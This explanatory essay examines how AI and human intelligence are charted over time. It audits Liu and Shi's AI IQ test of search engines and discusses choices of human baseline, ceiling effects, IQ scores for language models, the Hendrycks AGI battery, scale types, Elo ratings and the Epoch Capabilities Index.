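# Comparing the growth of AI and human intelligence: trend curves and the choice of yearly representatives

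## The question: will AI pass human intelligence or level off below it?

Researchers who want to know whether AI will overtake people often draw a chart with two lines, one for AI and one for humans, each plotting one test score per year. An early and unusually explicit version comes from Feng Liu and Yong Shi, researchers in Beijing who began giving search engines and people the same intelligence test in 2014.

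Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched three curves without plotting any data. Curve B shows human intelligence rising slowly. Curves A and C show two possible futures for AI. On curve A, AI rises quickly and passes the human curve at some date. On curve C, it comes ever closer to the human curve but never passes it. The researchers hoped that repeated testing would show which of the two fits better.

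Let H(t) be the human score at time t and M(t) the machine score. On curve A, M(t) is greater than H(t) after some date. On curve C, M(t) stays below H(t) at every date while the gap H(t) − M(t) shrinks towards zero. Since the human curve, B, keeps rising, a machine on curve C never stops improving, and in the long run it improves at the human pace. C is therefore a narrower claim than "AI will level off". An AI that stalled for good at half the human score would follow neither A nor C. One well-measured crossing is enough to rule out C, but no record of past years can establish it, because it is a claim about every future year.

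In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper with evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) found that a plateau and AI that broadly surpasses people are both plausible by 2030. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own forecasts. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science sorts its scenarios by how far AI outperforms people, from a minority of cognitive tasks to virtually all of them, so that government departments can test their policies against each case.

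### From a quarrel to a yearly test

*Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (Liu and Shi, 2015) contrasted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast that AI will overtake people in 2045 with the view of scientists who thought this was science fiction. Its example of a sceptic, the MIT computer scientist Rob Miller, granted that software beats people at keeping library records and finding cheap flights, but thought it could not invent new words or spread kitten videos. By December of that year, the argument had turned to the dangers of AI. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015) cited the fears of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates, and argued that the underlying question in the "AI threat" dispute was whether anyone can evaluate an AI system quantitatively at all.

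People were already using charts in this debate by 2015. In June of that year, the computer scientist William Wang (2015) complained in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") about an essay on superintelligence that had spread widely on the Chinese network WeChat. Among other faults, the essay included hand-drawn charts with no source or real data, he wrote.

The existing tests of machine intelligence could not supply such data. In the Turing test, a judge questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer. This produces only a verdict, but Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods*, wanted to measure what percentage of human intelligence a system has reached and how fast it is developing compared with people.

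In April 2015 Liu and Shi proposed testing people, search engines and other programs every year and recording the results, with special attention to any breakthrough in what they called knowledge innovation (making up a story, guessing, finding the rule behind a series). In December they added a chart. Each year, the researchers take the AI systems and the human subjects with the highest IQ as representatives, mark them on the chart, and see which of the two AI curves the points follow. The 2017 version is much the same and compares AI with "the highest-IQ humans". A *yearly representative* is the system or person whose score goes on the chart for a given year.

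This proposal is a real advance on arguing from anecdotes, and Liu and Shi's own paper of April 2015 shows why they needed it. They wrote that machine intelligence was growing fast in calculation and general knowledge but slowly in innovation. However, they had only one round of tests. Search engines scored zero on innovation in that round, but a single round cannot show how fast abilities are growing.

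The group then applied the rule only in part. It published AI scores for 2014 and 2016, and Google's rose from 26.5 to 47.28, still below the 55.5 for six-year-olds. It tested groups of people aged six, twelve and eighteen in 2014 and reprinted those scores beside the 2016 AI scores. The published data therefore give two points for the AI line and one for the human line, and that one is not the highest-IQ human of any year. Curve B, the slow rise of human intelligence, is an assumption in this work.

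### The choices inside the rule

Two laboratories could both follow the instruction "test both, take the best, plot the points" and produce different charts, because it leaves five choices open: which scale to use, which machine to test, which person to test, how to pick the best, and how to draw a line through the points.

Both lines need a common scale. Most work today uses a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Liu and Shi built their own, with 15 sub-tests weighted by a panel of 20 psychologists. In 2017 the group revised it and added abilities such as recognising emotions, disguising one's true intentions and moving to a given place. These may well be parts of intelligence, but scores on the old and new scales do not belong on the same axis unless somebody retests the old systems and the old human groups.

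Benchmarks stop being useful within months or years, as AI systems approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model that estimates the capability of each system and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one numerical scale. Systems that never took the same test can then be plotted on one line. Adding a human line would require people to take some of the same benchmarks.

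Without a shared scale of this kind, a *crossing* (the date when the AI line passes the human line) applies to only one measure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares the best AI score with a human score on six kinds of task. AI is ahead on graduate-level science questions and on diagnosing difficult medical cases, and behind on household work by robots and on a set of office tasks. The comparisons come from different years, one from 2023, so the chart is a poor guide to where AI stands now, but it does show that whether AI has passed humans can depend on the task.

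The *frontier* is the best AI performance available at a given date, under a stated rule about which systems count, and it depends heavily on that rule. Liu and Shi opened their April 2015 paper with Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but their 2014 pool held 50 search engines and did not include Watson. Even within the pool, the yearly representative changed with the version of the results. The conference slides for *The Search Engine IQ Test* (2014) put the Chinese engine so.com first with 25 and Google at 21, while Liu and Shi's later table for the same year has Google first with 26.5 and so.com at 23.5.

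Data on human performance is usually worse than data on AI performance. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI, but often the performance wasn't measured or the group isn't stated. The chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* assumes a human score of 100% for the office tasks and the household work, on the grounds that people routinely do such things. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for AI models that read images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit for the people taking part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for reports to state how many people took part, what their expertise was if the report calls them experts, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the one the AI took.

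Liu and Shi's answer, the highest-IQ human, is definite, but who that is depends on the group being considered. The top scorer among 150 volunteers and the top scorer among all humans are different people with different scores.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a test has a maximum score of 100 and researchers run it for five years.

| Year | Best AI system | Typical 18-year-old | Best person tested |
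|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 93 |
| 2 | 55 | 70 | 94 |
| 3 | 68 | 71 | 94 |
| 4 | 78 | 71 | 95 |
| 5 | 85 | 72 | 95 |

Compared with the typical 18-year-old, AI overtakes humans between year 3 and year 4, and the chart shows curve A. Compared with the best person, the gap is 53, 39, 26, 17 and 10 in successive years. It narrows every year but never closes, which matches the early part of curve C. The AI scores are identical in both cases. Both choices are defensible, since the first resembles the age groups that Liu and Shi tested and the second follows their rule.

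The choice of machine can also change the result. Suppose the table's AI column describes laboratory prototypes, and systems on public sale are two years behind them. The best product in year 5 then scores 68, and the crossing disappears even when AI is compared with the typical 18-year-old.

Picking the best has a wrinkle of its own. "The best AI of each year" can mean the top scorer among that year's systems, in which case the line may fall if a weak year follows a strong one. It can also mean the highest score anyone has reached so far. With s for the score of a system, the second reading is

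M(t) = the largest s among all systems released up to time t.

This is the *best-so-far line*, which can rise or stay flat but never fall. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls it the frontier envelope and plots it for five well-known benchmarks. Liu and Shi did not say which reading they meant, but they describe new representatives every year, which suggests the first.

Someone has to choose which shape of curve to fit to the points. In the table, the AI score rises by 15, then 13, then 10, then 7 points. If it keeps rising by 7 points a year, it reaches 99 in year 7 and passes the best person. If each rise is instead 3 points smaller than the last, the next two are 4 and 1, and the score levels off at 90. Five years of data are compatible with both, so a forecaster who has already decided between A and C will find a reasonable-looking curve to match.

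Real data behave similarly. Krakauer fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve, which rise steeply and then flatten, to each best-so-far line. He compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). An S-curve scored best for a general-knowledge exam and a set of graduate-level science questions, and a straight line scored best for two mathematics benchmarks. For a programming benchmark, the best-scoring shape was an S-curve that flattens at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. On the general-knowledge exam, the three shapes were nearly tied at 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0, and there were only seven data points. On the science questions, the S-curve scored clearly better than the straight line, but it levels off at 92% on a test with a maximum of 100%. A line can flatten there because few questions are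 left to get right, even if the systems could keep improving on a harder test.

The choice of years also matters, and it already figures in safety policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a danger threshold that a model crosses by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Applying it requires fitting the ordinary trend to past benchmark scores. Anthropic's policy pointed to 2018–2024 as the period to use, and OpenAI's to 2024 alone. The longer period gives a more precise slope, but if progress had already sped up by 2024, that year alone gives a steeper slope and so a higher threshold. The baseline period must also stay fixed. If it moved forward every year, a steady acceleration would keep raising the trend along with the progress, and a model might never cross the threshold.

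## Giving machines and people the same intelligence test

Liu and Shi wrote a test that both a search engine and a six-year-old could take. They based it on a model in which an intelligent system takes in knowledge, stores it, uses it to make new knowledge and gives knowledge back. The test has a group of questions for each of these four abilities.

### How the AI IQ scale works

Liu and Shi split the four abilities into 15 sub-tests. Their panel of psychologists set the weights using the Delphi method, which pools experts' judgments.

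| Ability | Sub-tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring knowledge | Text 3%, sound 3%, images 4% | 10% |
| Mastering knowledge | General knowledge 6%, translation 3%, calculation 6% | 15% |
| Innovating | Putting things in order 5%; association, creation, speculation, selection and discovering rules 12% each | 65% |
| Giving knowledge back | Text 3%, sound 3%, images 4% | 10% |

A test-taker's *absolute IQ* is the weighted sum of the sub-test scores:

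IQ = F₁W₁ + F₂W₂ + … + F₁₅W₁₅

Here F is the score on a sub-test, from 0 to 100, and W is its weight. An absolute IQ of 100 is therefore a perfect score, whereas on an ordinary IQ test 100 is the average.

The questions that Liu and Shi used in 2014 are easy. To test input, the tester types "1+1=?", reads it aloud or draws it on paper. A general knowledge question asks for the longest river in the world. For innovation, the test-taker picks the odd one out of snake, tree, tiger, dog and rabbit, or makes up a story from words such as sky, rainbow, panda and hunter. Another question asks where a person must be if a dropped pen floats around them. Each of the six input and output sub-tests has one question worth 100 points, and each of the other nine has four questions worth 25 points each. A search engine gets credit only if its first result contains the right answer and arrives within three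 minutes.

Google's score for 2014 works out as follows. It earned 10 points for taking in text, sound and images, 4.5 for three of the four general-knowledge questions, 3 for translation, 6 for calculation and 3 for answering in text. It earned nothing for innovation and nothing for answering in sound or pictures. That makes 26.5. Adding up the published sub-scores in the same way for the three human groups gives this comparison:

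| Ability (maximum) | Google | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mastering (15) | 13.5 | 3 | 6.75 | 12 |
| Innovating (65) | 0 | 32.5 | 57.75 | 65 |
| Giving back (10) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Absolute IQ | 26.5 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 97 |

Google was already ahead of the 18-year-olds at mastering knowledge, because they missed one general-knowledge question and two translations. Outside innovation, it scored 26.5 out of 35, more than the six-year-olds' 23 and almost as much as the twelve-year-olds' 26.75. Its low total comes from its innovation score and the weight the panel gave it. If the panel had given innovation less than about 17% of the total weight and kept the other weights in proportion, Google would have finished above the six-year-olds.

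### An audit of the scale

The human entries are hard to identify. Liu and Shi report 150 people in the abstract of their April 2015 paper and divide them into three groups of 50 in the text. But the table of human results has the heading "Results of Twenty Children IQ Test", and in December Liu and Shi wrote of three human subjects.

It is also odd that all 45 human sub-scores are multiples of 25, as they would be on one person's answer sheet. An average over 50 people who each answer four questions can fall on any half-point. *The Search Engine IQ Test based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithm* (Liu, 2014) gave the twelve-year-olds 85.25, which differs from the later 84.5 by exactly one translation question. Liu and Shi do not explain how they combined 50 people's results into one score.

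The maximum score of 100 causes a more serious problem. The 18-year-olds scored 97, so no machine can ever lead them by more than 3 points, the value of one question in five of the six innovation sub-tests. (One such question, which asks for the odd one out among red, green, blue, golden, yellow and white, seems to have no single right answer.) Curve A, on which AI rises well above people, can hardly appear on this scale. If the human representative is the best person tested, as the yearly rule requires, curve A may not be able to appear at all, because a machine can only tie with a person who scores 100. The chart would then resemble curve C even if the machine had become far more able than the person. This is called a *ceiling effect*, in which scores flatten because the test has a maximum, even if ability keeps rising.

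The innovation weight sets a second, lower ceiling of 35 for any system that earns no credit for innovation, however much it knows. That is 20.5 points below the six-year-olds' score. Liu and colleagues gave Google 47.28 in 2016, so if the 2014 weights still applied, at least 12.28 of those points came from innovation. That would be a striking change from zero, but they published only the totals. Such a score is also hard to reconcile with another part of the same paper, which sorts intelligent systems into seven grades and places websites and Google Brain in a grade with no creative ability.

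The marking or the weights must also have changed between the two rounds. With whole-number percentages as weights and answers worth 25 or 100 points, every possible total is a multiple of 0.25, but Google's 2016 score was 47.28. The human scores still dated from 2014, so the 8.22-point gap between Google and the six-year-olds compares results from two versions of the test. In December 2017 Liu and colleagues confused the record further by printing the 2016 machine scores under the heading for 2014 as well. The weights column in their revised scale is empty.

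Liu and Shi also published a relative score for every test-taker:

relative IQ = 100 + (absolute IQ − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) cover all 53 entries, 50 search engines and three human groups. The mean of the published absolute scores is 15.4 and the standard deviation is 17.0, so Google's relative score should be 100 + (26.5 − 15.4) ÷ 17.0, or about 100.7. Liu and Shi printed 102.13, which would require an absolute score of about 52. The printed figures for Baidu, so.com and Sogou are also too high, by 1.0 to 1.2, while the other 49 agree with the formula to within a tenth of a point. These errors raise the leading machines' scores relative to the human groups. Google is 1.7 points behind the six-year-olds by the formula, but only a quarter of a point behind in the printed figures.

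Even a correct relative score would be no use on a yearly chart, because it depends on who else takes the test. The 18-year-olds had an absolute score of 97 in both Liu's slides and the later table, but their relative score rose from 101.92 to 104.85 as the pool grew from seven search engines to 50.

A right answer can also show different things in a person and a machine. If a child and a search engine are both asked what goes with fish as the sky goes with birds, and both answer "sea", the child has probably worked out the relation. The engine has found a page containing the word, and the relation may have been worked out by whoever wrote the page. The input questions have a different flaw, which is that a six-year-old earns the points for images by seeing and reading, while a search engine earns them by having an image-search tool. According to Liu, Google lost to its Chinese rivals in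 the first version of the results mainly because it had no such tool. The later table gives it full marks for images, which accounts for 4 of the 5.5 points between its two scores.

### IQ tests written for people

Liu and Shi wrote a new test partly because they thought machines could not handle tests made for humans. However, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) had already described a much simpler program, about 960 lines long, that averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, with scores from 59 to 112.5.

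The program uses keywords to identify the type of question, then applies a fixed rule. For a number sequence, it checks for a few common patterns, such as a constant difference or ratio, and calculates the next term. If the question asks for letters that finish one word and begin another, it tries the possibilities in a word list. Sanghi and Dowe first reformatted most of the questions by hand, for example turning "wi..nt" into "2-wi-nt". The program had no method for number grids, odd-one-out questions or pictures. When they could not give it a multiple-choice question, they credited it with the average result of guessing, which is 1/n of a mark for a question with n options.

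Its near-average score also depends on the choice of tests. The program averaged 105.5 on the eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 77.75 on the other four. It did well on tests that relied on number patterns and calculation, and badly on those that required language or general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe left open whether to call the program intelligent or to conclude that IQ tests are easy to automate.

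The second reading is much more plausible. People who are good at continuing number series tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning, so a psychologist can learn something about a person's general abilities from an hour of puzzles. But the program's success with number series is no evidence of what else it can do.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged the builders of IBM's Watson to let it take a specially prepared set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the 2003 program, which took an undergraduate a quarter of a semester to write, had already gone some way towards meeting the challenge. They thought IQ tests were a better starting point than chess or quiz shows, but that more than a century of refinement had fitted the tests to humans. People who write IQ tests take for granted many abilities that almost all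 humans share but a machine may lack, so the tests don't measure them.

Test designers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it right. This method also fails for machines, because there is no comparable population of them and a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. There is a similar problem with *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. A test's link with *g* is a correlation across people. Machines in 2012 were good at arithmetic, which has a fairly weak link with *g* in humans, and could also do well at completing series, which has a strong one. The human correlations were therefore of little use in interpreting a machine's score.

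Detterman's side could have responded by choosing only questions that machines fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test separates people from current machines without measuring intelligence, and its designers have to replace it as machines improve. It would not work for a yearly chart, because the scale would change whenever AI caught up.

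They preferred to define difficulty mathematically. In a test from 1998, Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had defined the difficulty of a series as, roughly, the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. The test used series that needed 7 to 14 instructions, and people's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that the 2003 program could slightly outscore people on this test too. An exact definition of difficulty clarifies what a question requires, but a machine can still answer it with a trick that works only for that type of question.

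### IQ scores for language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are much harder to dismiss as tricks because they handle many kinds of question without separate rules for each. In 2023 the clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT verbal parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. Roivainen's Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* (2023) contrasts this score with the model's "amusing failures" and concludes that IQ tests alone miss some aspects of intelligence.

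Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) ranked 24 models by their scores on the Mensa Norway test as of June 2025, with OpenAI's o3 first at 135. The top ten were all text-only models, and models that took the test through images ranked lower. The test consists of picture puzzles, so somebody has to describe the pictures in words before a text-only model can attempt them. Sanghi and Dowe worried in 2003 that defining a picture in symbols might help the program too much. For a person, spotting the relevant shapes is part of the puzzle, but a written description can identify many of them in advance.

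A human IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test makers give the questions to a large sample, set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation at 15, which puts 135 at about the 99th percentile. A score of 135 for o3 means that it did as well on these puzzles as a person at that rank. It does not show that o3 would rank that high among people at planning a week's work or learning a new job, because the evidence linking puzzle scores to those abilities comes from humans.

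Training data weakens even the narrower claim. Companies train language models on vast amounts of text, which may include well-known tests and their answers. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without solving the problems. For this reason junyu33 (2026), in *LLM Numerial IQ Test*, chose a less famous numerical test for 20 model configurations. The blogger suspected that its scoring was inflated but thought it still useful for comparing models. That is a reasonable use, though the test is free online and may be in the training data too. New questions of the same type would be a stronger safeguard.

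The psychologist Russell Warne, chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test, objects to giving such tests to AI models at all. *ChatGPT's IQ* (Warne, 2025) argues that IQ tests measure human reasoning, which comes from biology and development, while ChatGPT predicts words from statistical patterns. But predicting words does not rule out reasoning, since predicting the next word of a difficult argument may require something like it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's point about norms is stronger because it holds however the model works. A model's IQ score cannot be interpreted like a person's until someone shows that models' puzzle scores correlate with their other abilities as people's do.

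The newest charts nonetheless use IQ as their vertical axis. The website AI IQ, which has no connection with Liu and Shi's scale, plots an estimated IQ for each company's main models. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* put the improvement at roughly 60 points in the 30 months from October 2023, or four standard deviations on a human test. The site also gives an emotional-intelligence score, which is easier to analyze. The site converts a model's ratings on two public rankings into "EQ" points along a scale made of straight segments, then averages the two. The slopes of those segments determine how many points an improvement adds, so different slopes could make the same progress look faster or slower.

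### A test battery based on human abilities

Krakauer observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws its test from that literature. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying how people's scores on many different tests correlate.

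| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

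The total more than doubled, but the scores for three of the ten abilities did not change. Both models scored zero on storage, the ability to take in something new and keep it. One sample question for this ability asks for the name of a person met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could reach 90% and still have no lasting memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

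This battery does more than a single IQ score to address the problem that the same answer can come from different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a *capability contortion* when a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. A model with a very large working memory can reread a whole month of notes for each question, which looks like remembering from the outside. A model that invents facts can look them up with a search tool. Testing storage, working memory and accurate recall separately makes it possible to distinguish some of these workarounds from the ability itself. To guard against memorised answers, the researchers advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. They also treat success on any one dataset as necessary for passing a task but usually not sufficient.

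The drawback of this flexibility is that two graders can give the same model different scores, because the battery is a list of tasks with no fixed set of questions and people mark it by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable. On a yearly chart, though, a change of grader or questions could be mistaken for a change in AI.

The human line is even weaker here, because Hendrycks and colleagues define the human level as 100%, whereas Liu and Shi tested people. They say 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, which is more than a college degree implies. The mathematics questions include calculus, so an adult who has forgotten it would lose up to 2%. Many educated people would presumably score below the "human" level. AI cannot score above 100%, so this scale cannot show curve A either.

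*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the remaining doubt about whether the adapted questions measure the same property in machines as in people. It is also unclear whether the memory, tools and prompting that testers allow are comparable. Decades of research support Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a description of people, but human validation cannot settle either point. That would take evidence from machines, for example that models with high scores for on-the-spot reasoning also solve new problems outside the battery.

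No later official scores exist to extend the line. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although AI had changed a great deal by then. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, described a model that scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had helped to solve open problems in mathematics. These advances could not raise the score in the mathematics row, because GPT-5 already had full marks there.

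Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The battery's reasoning section tests a similar ability, but full marks for reasoning would add only 3 points to GPT-5's total. Astra's score also varied with the software used to connect it to the games. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own version, which improved the model's memory. Anyone adding Astra to a chart would have to decide whether to count that software as part of the system.

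ARC-AGI-3 gives a partial check on whether a person and a machine are doing the same thing, because it records how many actions each takes. A program that tries every move can finish a game without learning much. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded. Brute-force programs do, but once the leading models have worked out a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people. That is better evidence of a shared ability than a matching score. But it covers only learning within a game, and according to Forrester, what Astra learns is lost when the run ends, so the result at best leaves the battery's zero for long-term storage in doubt.

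## What the vertical axis can and cannot measure

GPT-4 scored 27% on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 clearly did better, but whether it was twice as capable, or whether another 30 points would be equal progress, depends on what kind of scale the battery uses.

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner was a fraction of a second or ten minutes ahead of the next runner. On an *interval scale*, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in what is measured. Warming a room from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same change as warming it from 15 to 20, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is just the freezing point of water. A *ratio scale* has a true zero, so multiplication also makes sense, and a four-kilogram bag weighs twice as much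 as a two-kilogram bag.

The three also differ in how freely someone can redraw them without losing information:

| Scale | Redrawing that loses nothing | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any function that keeps the order | Which value is higher |
| Interval | y = mx + c, with m above zero | Also how one difference compares with another |
| Ratio | y = mx, with m above zero | Also how many times larger one value is |

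### Why a crossing is firmer than a trend

Let g be any function that keeps the order of the scores. Then

M(t) > H(t) exactly when g(M(t)) > g(H(t)).

If AI passed people on a certain date on one scale, it passed them on the same date on every scale that puts the scores in the same order. But the shape of the lines can change with the scale. In this invented example, the AI score doubles every year and the human score stays at 10. The last two columns show both scores rescaled.

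| Year | Score | Logarithm (base 2) | 100 − 100 ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 75 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 93.75 |
| Human, every year | 10 | 3.3 | 90 |

AI accelerates in the score column, rises in a straight line in the logarithm column and levels off in the last column. In all three, it passes the human level between year 4 and year 5.

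A forecast crossing is much less secure than a past one, because its date depends not only on the order of the scores but also on the shape of the line, which changes with the scale. Suppose the human score were 100, which is 6.6 on the logarithmic scale and 99 on the last scale. If a forecaster in year 5 assumes that AI will keep gaining as many points a year as it gained in the past year, the crossing is 10.5 years away on the original scale, 2.6 years on the logarithmic scale and 10 months on the last.

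Liu and Shi's curve A, on which AI overtakes people, needs only an ordinal scale. Their curve C needs more than the order of the scores, because AI has to keep getting closer to people while staying below them. If the AI score goes from 40 to 43 while the human score goes from 80 to 82, the gap narrows from 40 to 39. Squaring all the scores keeps their order, but the gap then widens from 4,800 to 4,875. So when both scores are rising, whether AI is catching up can depend on the scale.

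A test with a ceiling can make the crossing date unreliable, because abilities above the ceiling all get the same score and can't be ranked. If researchers test only once a year, they know which two tests the crossing falls between, but not the exact date. Joining the points in the table with straight lines puts the crossing a quarter, a third or two fifths of the way through the year, depending on the column.

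When the human line is an average, switching to a logarithmic scale can change whether the AI is ahead. Suppose the line is the mean of two people who score 1 and 16. Their mean is 8.5, so an AI that scores 8 is behind. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the two people score 0 and 4, with a mean of 2, and the AI scores 3 and is ahead. A line that follows the best scorer, or the middle scorer of an odd-numbered group, does not have this problem, because the same person holds that position on both scales.

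### Percentages and Elo ratings

The simplest axis is a percentage:

score = 100 × questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked

The percentage of correct answers is a ratio scale, so a score of 60% means twice as many correct answers as 30%. How that score relates to ability depends on which questions the designer chose. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark separates systems near that level very well but is almost useless for others. If their difficulty varies widely, it covers a wide range of systems but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy. The score of an AI that improved at a steady rate would rise sharply on the first version and gradually on the second.

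The essay *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* makes a similar point about FrontierMath, which had 300 problems at the time. A 20-point gain means that a model solved 60 more problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one missing skill that 60 similar problems required. Telling which requires looking at the problems.

*Elo ratings*, which come from chess, use the results of contests. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

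P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

A lead of 100 points gives player A a 64% chance of beating player B, whether the ratings are 300 and 200 or 3,000 and 2,900. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. Where draws are possible, the formula gives the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Each rating R corresponds to a strength, S = 10^(R ÷ 400), and A's chance of winning is S_A ÷ (S_A + S_B). Strength is on a ratio scale, since doubling it doubles a player's odds against every opponent. This assumes that players can be put in a single order, which fails if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

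Elo therefore has real intervals, but they measure the odds of winning rather than how much better one competitor is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Gregory Lewis, 2026), the most thorough critique of AI's vertical axes, illustrates this with two job applicants. Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. If each hiring decision counts as a match, Alice has a huge rating lead with the first employer and a tiny one with the second, although neither applicant has changed. Public leaderboards that rate chatbots by asking people to vote between two answers have the same problem, because a small difference that voters reliably notice produces a large lead.

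### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An *item response model* estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from right and wrong answers. Education researchers developed such models to compare students who had sat different exams. The research group Epoch AI uses one for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The index grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues, and according to Epoch AI's *Overview* it now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

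performance(m, b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same percentage increase can represent very different gains in estimated capability, and the index corrects for this.

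The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between scores therefore don't measure how much more capable one model is than another. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on this scale, but 46% or 35% higher on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, where GPT-5 had 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81 and 1.97.

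This arbitrariness is harmless on an interval scale, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is harder to tell whether equal steps in ECI are equal steps in capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI, and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

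Lewis disagrees, because the size of the steps comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which the modellers chose. With that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that levels off at 100%, with which the first gain takes about one and a half times as much extra capability as the second. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-shaped curve 86.4%. The S-shaped curve did slightly better on the Akaike criterion, and they judged that the two performed similarly well.

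The chess rating system switched from one curve to another because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. AI benchmark scores can't settle the choice of curve in this way because they are too noisy near 0% and 100%, where the candidate curves differ most.

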